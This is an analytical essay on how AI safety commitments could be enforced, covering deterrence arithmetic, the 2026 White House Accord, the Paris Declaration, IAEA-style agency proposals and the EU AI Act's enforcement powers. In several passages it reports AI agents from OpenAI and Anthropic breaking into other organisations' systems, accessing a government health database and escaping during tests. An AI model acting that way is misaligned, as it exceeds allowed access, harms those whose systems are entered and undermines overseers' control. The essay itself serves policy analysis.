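# Enforcing AI safety commitments without a world agency: trade access, compute controls, liability and audits

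## What makes an AI safety promise enforceable?

An AI safety commitment is a promise by a company or a government to keep the development or use of artificial intelligence within certain limits. Companies and governments have made many such commitments since 2023. Few carry a penalty for breaking them, and there is no world agency (a single international body with authority to set, inspect and enforce AI rules everywhere) to impose one. Whether anything else could impose penalties depends on what enforcement requires.

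Most of these commitments concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier developers, the companies that build them, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Developers train a model by running software that processes large amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output is useful. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which they can later shut off. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and they cannot recall the copies people have saved.

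Training also takes compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, which engineers count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship and plug in, while weights can be sent as easily as any other data. Much of the later argument about enforcement depends on that difference.

AI safety commitments vary in what they require. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies. Some called for outside oversight of the companies' systems, but Fortune (2023) noted that nobody had specified who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. In the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than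 the company's best existing one, and the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Other commitments are to report incidents or to let a government review a model before launch. In August 2026 the White House discussed a framework for pre-launch review with several developers, with no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The most demanding commitments are to AI restraint, which means keeping the development or release of advanced AI within agreed safety limits, including by slowing or pausing it.

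### Five parts of enforcement

Enforcing any of these promises requires a rule precise enough that someone can break it, a way to detect the breach, a way to attribute it to a particular party, a consequence the party would rather avoid, and someone able and willing to impose it.

An enforceable promise must be precise enough for others to tell when it has been broken. A developer that promises to "take biological risks seriously" can do almost anything and claim to have kept its word. It would be easier to hold the developer to a promise not to release a model until a named outside laboratory has tested whether it helps with weapons. Breaches can also be hard to detect, because training happens inside private data centres and a company may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. Even when harm is obvious, it may be unclear who is responsible, for example if a stranger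 downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and causes harm with it.

Imposing the consequence requires leverage, the power to penalize another party or withhold a benefit from it so that it keeps a commitment. An enforcer that has this power may still be unwilling to use it. For example, a government may have every legal power it needs and still decline to punish a company that its army or stock market depends on. If any of the five is missing, there is an enforcement gap, meaning conduct that the rule covers but the enforcer cannot detect, reach or punish.

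A long list of duties can hide such gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that the obligations in a blueprint for a federal AI framework must be met in sequence, and that some, including third-party audits and comparable transparency reports, depend on prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state. This seems right, and it applies well beyond that blueprint. For example, an audit requirement means little until someone has decided what the auditor must examine.

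### The deterrence condition

Suppose all five parts exist to some degree. Whether the rule changes anyone's conduct is then partly a matter of arithmetic. Economists of crime, following Gary Becker's work in the 1960s, treat a would-be offender as someone comparing a gain with a risk. If G is the gain from breaking the rule, p the probability of punishment and F the size of the penalty, the rule deters when

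G < p × F.

Suppose a developer could beat a rival to market by skipping two months of required safety tests, and the head start is worth $200 million. If the fine for skipping them is $1 billion and the chance of having to pay it is 30%, the expected penalty is $300 million, so the company runs the tests. Now suppose legislators raise the fine to $10 billion to look tough, but let the inspectorate decline until the chance of punishment is 1%. The expected penalty drops to $100 million, so the company skips the tests even though the fine is ten times larger.

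Legislators could try to fix this by raising the fine again. If the chance of being fined is 1%, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion, but a company cannot pay more than it has. If this one has $8 billion in assets, it can lose at most $8 billion, whatever the statute provides, so its expected penalty is at most $80 million.

The probability p is a product of several of the five parts. Suppose the chance of detecting the breach is 50%, the chance of then attributing it to the company is 60%, and the chance that the enforcer then acts is 50%. Then p is 15%, and the expected penalty from the original $1 billion fine is $150 million, which is too little. An enforcer known to act 80% of the time would raise the expected penalty to $240 million, which is enough, without any change in the fine.

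The condition is a simplification. It assumes that a company knows the odds and weighs them rationally, and it ignores delay, although managers worry less about a fine ten years away than one due next year. It also treats G as fixed. A developer that believes its rivals are cutting corners will put a higher value on doing the same, because compliance then means falling behind. If a developer is convinced that the first company to reach some level of capability will win nearly everything, G may be larger than any fine a court would impose.

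### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes the Accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and for models hacking into systems on their own. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator should check this independently. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

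The Accord does poorly on precision. The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. A former staff member of CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments, argued in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show such a sentence to be false. A contract uses "shall" or "will". On this reading, the companies firmly promised only to hold regular meetings about standards. This is slightly too harsh, because the signatories also declare in a closing sentence, quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, that their companies "are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it.

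Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* cited the governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky, who pointed out that the signatories defined neither "robust internal controls" nor "alignment" (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend) and proposed no way to measure them. Wheeler (2026) similarly complains, in *Trump's ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, that the companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company with weak controls could call them robust, and no outsider could prove otherwise.

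Some of this improved in December. After a meeting on the 3rd, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. It is now clear what would count as a failure, such as not having hired an auditor by the deadline. The commitment on board review is softer. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, described the deadlines as binding, which is more than that wording supports, and added that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them.

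Detecting violations depends almost entirely on the companies. They choose and pay their own auditors, which raises large questions about the auditors' independence, and the National Law Review noted that they have no duty to publish the results. Attribution is the Accord's best feature, because each signatory answers for its own models under its own name. But a lawsuit over the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has already raised the question of whether a company can defend itself by arguing that its system acted autonomously. The plaintiffs argue that it cannot, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

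The agreement contains no penalty, and the signatories designated no agency to supervise compliance. Trump called it "morally binding". When asked about bad actors, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with them. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman has since opened an investigation of several AI companies. It also reports that a White House task force is considering how existing liability law might apply to these companies.

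So officials have power over these companies and some willingness to use it, but nothing links that power to the Accord. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank broadly friendly to the agreement, objected that no one had specified which sanctions the government may impose or when, which leaves the executive wide latitude. Cato's concern is abuse, but the same latitude can also weaken deterrence. If a careful company is nearly as likely to be penalized as a careless one, taking care gives it little protection, so p in the condition above has to mean the extra chance of punishment that a breach brings.

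### Paris and Dumfries House

Nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026. They included the leaders of France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and the companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The list of signatories in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not include the United States, China, Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI.

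The drafting is firmer than the Accord's in places. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. An inspector could check for a shutdown mechanism. The signatories also agreed to comply strictly with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Governments promised protected channels for whistleblowers, which would help with detection. But independent evaluation applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help. The governments recognised a need for legal frameworks that clarify accountability for large-scale damage, but they set no penalty, so any penalty and its enforcer would have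 to come from national law, in countries where few of the largest developers have their headquarters.

The Dumfries House Principles are even weaker as instruments of enforcement. They were launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, after talks that King Charles III had convened in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. Accounts differ on whether anyone signed. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, referred to signatories such as Anthropic and Nvidia, while Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to the principles but that none had formally signed. The foundation's announcement mentions contributors and participants but lists no signatories, which favours the second account.

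Most of the ten principles, such as that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", are too general to break. One is more specific and requires that decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or liberty remain genuinely human. But the people who would violate it are mostly commanders, judges and hospital managers, who were not among those who agreed to it at the palace.

### A test from investment law

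American law already has a standard for judging promises of this general kind. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risks. If it finds one, it can either recommend that the president block the deal or make approval conditional on security commitments by the parties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The former staff member writing in Homeland Security News Wire says the law requires any such agreement to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

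The last three requirements mostly overlap with the five parts. Verifying means establishing that a party has done what it promised, and monitoring means continuing to check, which matters when a developer retrains its models every few months. Enforceability covers the consequence and the enforcer. Effectiveness goes beyond the five parts and concerns whether the promise would remove the danger if everyone kept it. For example, anyone can check whether a company has met the December deadline for hiring an auditor, but the company could meet it with an auditor who sees nothing important.

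CFIUS also has direct leverage, because investors want a deal and the committee can hold it up. The Accord had no comparable leverage behind it. The six companies did not need the president's signature to train or release a model, and Trump had declined to create such a requirement in his executive order of 2 June 2026. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points to a clause stating that nothing in that order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. In the deterrence condition, the Accord left G unchanged. The former CFIUS staff member made the same point, saying that the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities did not change.

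### The case for voluntary terms

Defenders of the Accord reply that this judges it by the wrong standard. AI changes quickly, so a regulation specifying how a developer must build a model could be obsolete within a year or two, whereas a general expectation of working controls and independent tests would probably stay useful longer. This argument has some merit, as the National Law Review acknowledges, but it doesn't justify leaving out penalties. The same article describes a scheme in which Congress makes controls and audits compulsory while leaving the technical details to companies and evaluators.

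The accord's defenders also argue that penalties already exist outside its text. Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026) gives a partisan version of this argument, in which companies that release unsafe AI face lawsuits, departing customers and angry investors. The Cato Institute argues more carefully that the FTC can punish a company for breaking a public promise, and that audits would help a court tell negligence from a true accident. There is evidence that companies take such risks into account. Duball reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". In the week of the signing, OpenAI announced that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, though no licensing rule required it to hold the model back.

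This defence is stronger than the Accord's critics tend to allow, but p is its weak point. Customers can only leave a careless developer if they find out that it was careless, and the audit reports may stay private. Customers also have less reason to leave when the harm falls on others. Courts generally act only after someone is injured and sues, which works poorly for harms too large for any company to pay for. It is also unclear what happens to a new developer that never signed. The Cato Institute suggests that judges might come to treat the Accord as an industry standard binding on everyone, but concedes that this would take time. The Accord's closing lines hold open the hope that law will replace its voluntary terms. The companies that signed in 2023 also expected regulation to follow, but three years later the president still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse.

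Other tools could supply the missing parts, and they take effect at different stages. Before training, governments can keep advanced chips out of certain hands through export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. During training, they can monitor chips already sold or attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. Third-party audits, in which a body outside the developer's control examines its models and practices, can take place during training and again before release. At release, a government can refuse market access, the legal permission to sell or offer a product in its territory, and can apply export law to the model itself. A group of governments could impose trade penalties at any time on countries that tolerate unsafe development. Legal liability takes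 effect only after harm, but a developer that expects to pay damages may start taking care well before then.

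## Would a single world agency solve the enforcement problem?

The tools just listed belong to separate governments, courts and auditors. Some politicians and AI executives would rather create a single world agency, and they usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the model. The IAEA, based in Vienna, checks whether countries are turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. It has existed since 1957 and several governments have broken its rules, so there is a record of what happened after those violations.

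### How nuclear inspection works

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to build nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA check all its nuclear material. Each government declares what it holds and where. Inspectors visit the declared sites, weigh and sample the material, attach seals, install cameras and compare the results with the operator's accounts. They look for the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which for plutonium means 8 kilograms. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. The agency then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared places, though each country can choose whether to accept it.

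If the figures don't add up and the government cannot explain why, the matter goes to the IAEA's 35-country board. The board can vote to find the country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency's own penalties, such as withdrawing technical help, are mild for a government that wants a bomb. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto them.

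In North Korea's case, the IAEA found a violation but depended on states to enforce the rules. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so more than once. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance. The Security Council only asked it to reconsider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States negotiated a freeze in 1994, which later collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002. The Council imposed its first broad sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb and more than thirteen years after the board's first finding. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

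In Iran's case, an exiled opposition group disclosed the hidden uranium enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, and the agency's inspectors then established how much Iran had concealed. Its board found Iran non-compliant in 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from December 2006. But the heaviest economic pressure came in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear program in 2015.

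That deal's negotiators also found a way around the veto. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, over Russian and Chinese objections. But the permanent members had agreed to it for another country, and it is hard to imagine them agreeing to it for themselves.

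So the IAEA does well on the first three of the five parts of enforcement: a precise rule, detection and attribution. States are responsible for the other two, supplying the consequence and deciding whether to impose it. In the earlier example, the probability of punishment was 15%, too low to deter the developer. If good inspectors raise the chances of detection and attribution to 90% each, and the enforcer still acts half the time, the probability rises to about 40%, enough for the same fine to deter the developer. But if the new arrangement also gives the decision to a council that acts only 5% of the time, the probability falls to about 4%, lower than the 15% without an agency.

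This problem would be more serious for AI than it has been for nuclear weapons. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and both countries have a veto on the Security Council, so an AI agency that reported to the Council could not punish either country without its consent. The nuclear treaty avoided this difficulty by exempting the five countries that already had weapons. An AI treaty that exempted the United States and China would leave out most of the companies it was meant to restrain.

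### The proposals so far

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", meaning efforts to build AI far more capable than people. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, who recount this history in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), thought the search for a single institution had faded within a year, but it has since revived.

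China announced a plan for a global AI body in the summer of 2025. An opinion article for TRT World says the plan is based on equal access to AI, closer collaboration across borders and easing bottlenecks such as hardware restrictions. If that description is right, the body would mainly spread AI, and it could weaken export controls on chips, one of the few forms of leverage governments already have.

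The proposal closest to the IAEA is a joint statement of 21 September 2026, signed by the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers of twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the statement with Finland's president, compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body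 to oversee AI development* (2026).

Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. The statement also does not specify what the assembled states would do once a threshold was crossed. Convening them resembles the IAEA's referral to the Security Council, but they would lack the Council's power to order sanctions.

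Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a more modest body, a "technology stability board", in a Bloomberg interview. Giornale di Brescia's *Carney propone organismo globale per la stabilità tecnologica per l'IA* reported the interview on 14 September. His model was the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. That board monitors the world's financial system and recommends rules, but it cannot fine or close a bank, and national regulators decide whether to adopt its recommendations.

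Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has described a board that would evaluate models before release to make sure they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The Financial Stability Board doesn't examine individual banks in this way. Someone would have to give the new board access to unreleased models, and a government would have to be ready to block a model that failed. On 3 December Solomon said Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly", but he did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the board was confirmed, Global News (2026) reported.

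### American refusal and European persistence

President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States welcomed international dialogue, but that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). He said that the American people's representatives would regulate for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people.

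This answer works for countries whose citizens mainly face risks from companies at home, but it does less for other countries. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia can regulate what OpenAI sells to Australians, but OpenAI trains and tests its models largely beyond the reach of Australian inspectors.

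China, by contrast, has said publicly that it does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China risks little by taking this position while the United States refuses, and the position does not yet commit it to admitting inspectors. When Carney met President Xi Jinping on 17 November, the Canadian account of the meeting recorded an agreement to strengthen cooperation but included no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

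The European Union renewed its push for a global agreement after the US midterm elections in November, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that officials in Brussels hoped a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies would make a deal more likely. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss global governance with Congress, though she said it would take time. It may take longer than the election result suggests, because the president has to ratify a treaty after two-thirds of the Senate consent. Trump can therefore keep the United States out of a treaty-based agency while he is in office. A Democratic Congress could pass domestic rules, but it would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

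### One institution or several?

Even with American support, a single agency might be the wrong design. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of trade, environmental and other international bodies, and finds two clear advantages in centralising.

A central body can be powerful enough to influence other agreements. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with World Trade Organization rules. Where no central body exists, agreements can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to chemicals called HFCs, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. Centralising also saves money and makes it easier for poorer countries to take part, since they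 cannot afford to send experts to a dozen forums.

But central institutions are slow to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. A later agreement among 125 parties to cut them by 38% took 91 months. Cihon and colleagues expect talks to drag on when a few states have much larger stakes in a technology than the rest, or when companies know far more about it than governments do. Both conditions hold for AI. A central institution can also be brittle, because companies need to capture only one regulator, and a body that fails without collapsing may get in the way of a better one.

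The most important objection for enforcement is called the dilemma of breadth and depth. An agreement can have many members or strict rules, but seldom both. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew anyway. An AI agency designed to win over the current White House would probably be weakened in the same way, with no more certainty that the United States would stay.

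Klein and Patrick conclude that several overlapping institutions are more likely and more suitable than a single one. They separate four functions: providing authoritative scientific knowledge, promoting common norms and standards, sharing AI's benefits widely, and protecting collective security. Each could have its own membership. A scientific panel can admit everyone, for example, while an arrangement to deter dangerous uses of AI might begin with a few like-minded governments. Where possible, governments would adapt existing bodies instead of creating new ones.

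This plan is more realistic because one function can go ahead while another is stuck, but it weakens enforcement. If three bodies define a serious incident in three ways, a developer can report to the most lenient and claim to have complied. Cihon and colleagues think such forum shopping is sometimes useful, and that separate bodies may come to coordinate over time without central direction. They recommended monitoring whether this happened. Six years later, it had not happened for the definition of an AI incident. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, was still asking the Security Council for a common one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

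### What an agency could add

The need for common standards is therefore a good argument for an agency, and some of the companies accept it. Altman asked the same Council meeting for shared ways to measure capabilities and assess risks. Without them, a model could pass in one country and fail in another because the testers checked for different things, and a government that wanted to punish a failure would have trouble convincing others that the model had failed.

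The need for neutral inspectors is an even better argument for a world agency. China is unlikely to let American officials examine its data centres or to believe their reports, and the same is true of the United States with Chinese officials. International inspectors would be more likely to get access and to be believed, and their findings could also clear a country of suspicion. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded anyway and found that the agency had been right. The episode suggests that neutral inspectors can establish the facts, but it shows again that they cannot control what powerful states do with them.

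The TRT World article argues that inspection cannot work for AI because developers can train models in secret, store them on consumer hardware and copy them anywhere, whereas nuclear warheads are large and easy to count. This is largely true of finished models but much less true of frontier training, which needs many chips and a lot of electricity. An inspectorate would therefore do better to start with data centres than with copies of the weights.

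An agency could also give a say to countries that have no AI industry but bear the risks. Guterres called for this in November, along with independent oversight, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). If the United States and a few allies penalise a foreign developer, its government can say that they are protecting their own companies. That complaint is harder to sustain after a finding by a body in which the accused country has a vote. The IAEA's findings probably made it easier for Russia and China to vote for the Security Council's sanctions on Iran in 2006.

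The last advantage of a world agency is that it could cover more countries. A coalition of like-minded governments binds only its members, and a developer could move to a country outside it. The IAEA applies safeguards in more than 180 countries, far more than any coalition on AI is likely to attract soon. But a treaty also binds only the countries that join it, and India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

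In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former official of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, disputes that setting up an international body must take a decade. She cites the International Energy Agency, which governments created soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Both were set up quickly, but they began as small groups of mostly rich countries. Governments could probably set up a similar AI body quickly, and it could write standards and test models. However, it would at first lack the neutrality and wide membership that make a world agency attractive.

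The other tools most lack those two qualities. A government that closes its market to a model, or a coalition that makes trade depend on certifying other countries' AI rules, has to show that its complaint is more than protectionism. A finding from a neutral inspectorate would help, but someone would still have to impose the penalty. In nearly seventy years, the IAEA has never had the power to impose one on a government determined to resist, and none of the 2026 proposals would give an AI agency that power.

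## Can a government close its market to an unsafe AI system?

Any government can decide what companies may sell on its territory, whereas none of the proposed agencies could punish a developer. China, for example, makes developers register generative AI services before offering them to the public. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the fullest attempt to use market access to make frontier AI safer. It binds any company offering a model in the EU's 27 countries, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules for general-purpose models, or tell them to withdraw a model. By early December there was no public sign that it had done either.

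### What the Act requires

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude qualify. Companies that put these models on the market, which the Act calls providers, must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

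Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", either because it is very capable or because it otherwise has a large effect on the European market. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such a risk. According to the European Commission, the provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The risks include chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties still apply if the provider publishes the model's weights. Some open-source models are exempt from part of the paperwork, but those with systemic risk are not, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*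 (2026).

A duty to "assess and mitigate" risks is too vague to enforce on its own. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, makes it more precise. For example, a developer that suffers a serious cybersecurity breach should send a first report within five days. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

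### From questions to withdrawal

According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Four articles of the Act set out those powers.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

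If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 experts. Under the Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what they tested. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous twelve months. By comparison, companies that signed the White House Accord choose their own auditors.

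Under Article 93, the Commission can close the market to a model by requesting that its provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also request that the provider comply with its basic duties or, if an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern", reduce a risk. Withdrawal, however, need only be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably expect strong evidence. A provider can also volunteer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

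Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, send the provider its preliminary findings, and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Because these steps take time, the July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases before it opens proceedings, if the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act. This is the closest thing in the EU system to an emergency power. But the four articles do not mention interim measures, and a developer could argue in court that the Commission had no authority to add them.

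### The price of breaking the rules

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion. Its maximum fine is

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Withdrawal could cost much more. If the developer earns 20% of its revenue in the EU, it would lose €8 billion a year, and the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine after about eight weeks. If it earns 10% there, this would take about sixteen weeks. More generally, if s is the EU's share of the developer's revenue and t is the length of the withdrawal in years, withdrawal costs more revenue than the maximum fine when

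s × t > 0.03.

This comparison overstates the difference somewhat, because a fine comes out of profit, while a developer that loses customers also saves the cost of serving them. If that cost is half the revenue, the loss from leaving the EU falls to €4 billion a year. A developer short of chips could also use the spare capacity to serve customers elsewhere. And if the Commission withdrew only the developer's newest model, many Europeans would use the previous one.

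The penalties also have a weakness, which is that a provider could lose less by refusing to withdraw a model than by complying. The fine for refusing, under Article 101, has the same 3% ceiling. The developer in the example would lose €4 billion in profit by staying out of the EU for a year, but at most €1.2 billion from a single fine for refusing. Refusal would be harder in practice, because the Commission could presumably fine the company again, and European banks and manufacturers would hesitate to build on a model that their regulator wanted removed. But none of the four articles gives the Commission a way to switch the service off.

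Even so, a fine of €1.2 billion is enough to deter many violations. A developer that could gain €200 million by skipping safety tests would run them if it thought the chance of paying the full fine was above one in six. But the chance may not be that high, and the Commission may not impose anything close to the maximum.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Within a month of gaining its new powers, the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. These companies had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Most of the requests were not about dangerous capabilities,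 but a separate set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but it confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the scientific panel on 9 October. She confirmed an investigation of both companies soon afterwards, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Euronews called this the Act's first enforcement test in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, how the companies had changed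 their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk reports.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

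Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission is unwilling to go further, but its record under another law suggests that penalties will come slowly. In December 2023 it opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and it imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029, when the models involved would probably be obsolete. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She is probably right, because developers are now learning how likely the Commission is to act.

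The companies may also dispute whether the Act applies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers contest its scope because the agents were still in testing when they escaped. A Commission official told reporters that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market.

### Relying on the companies' own reports

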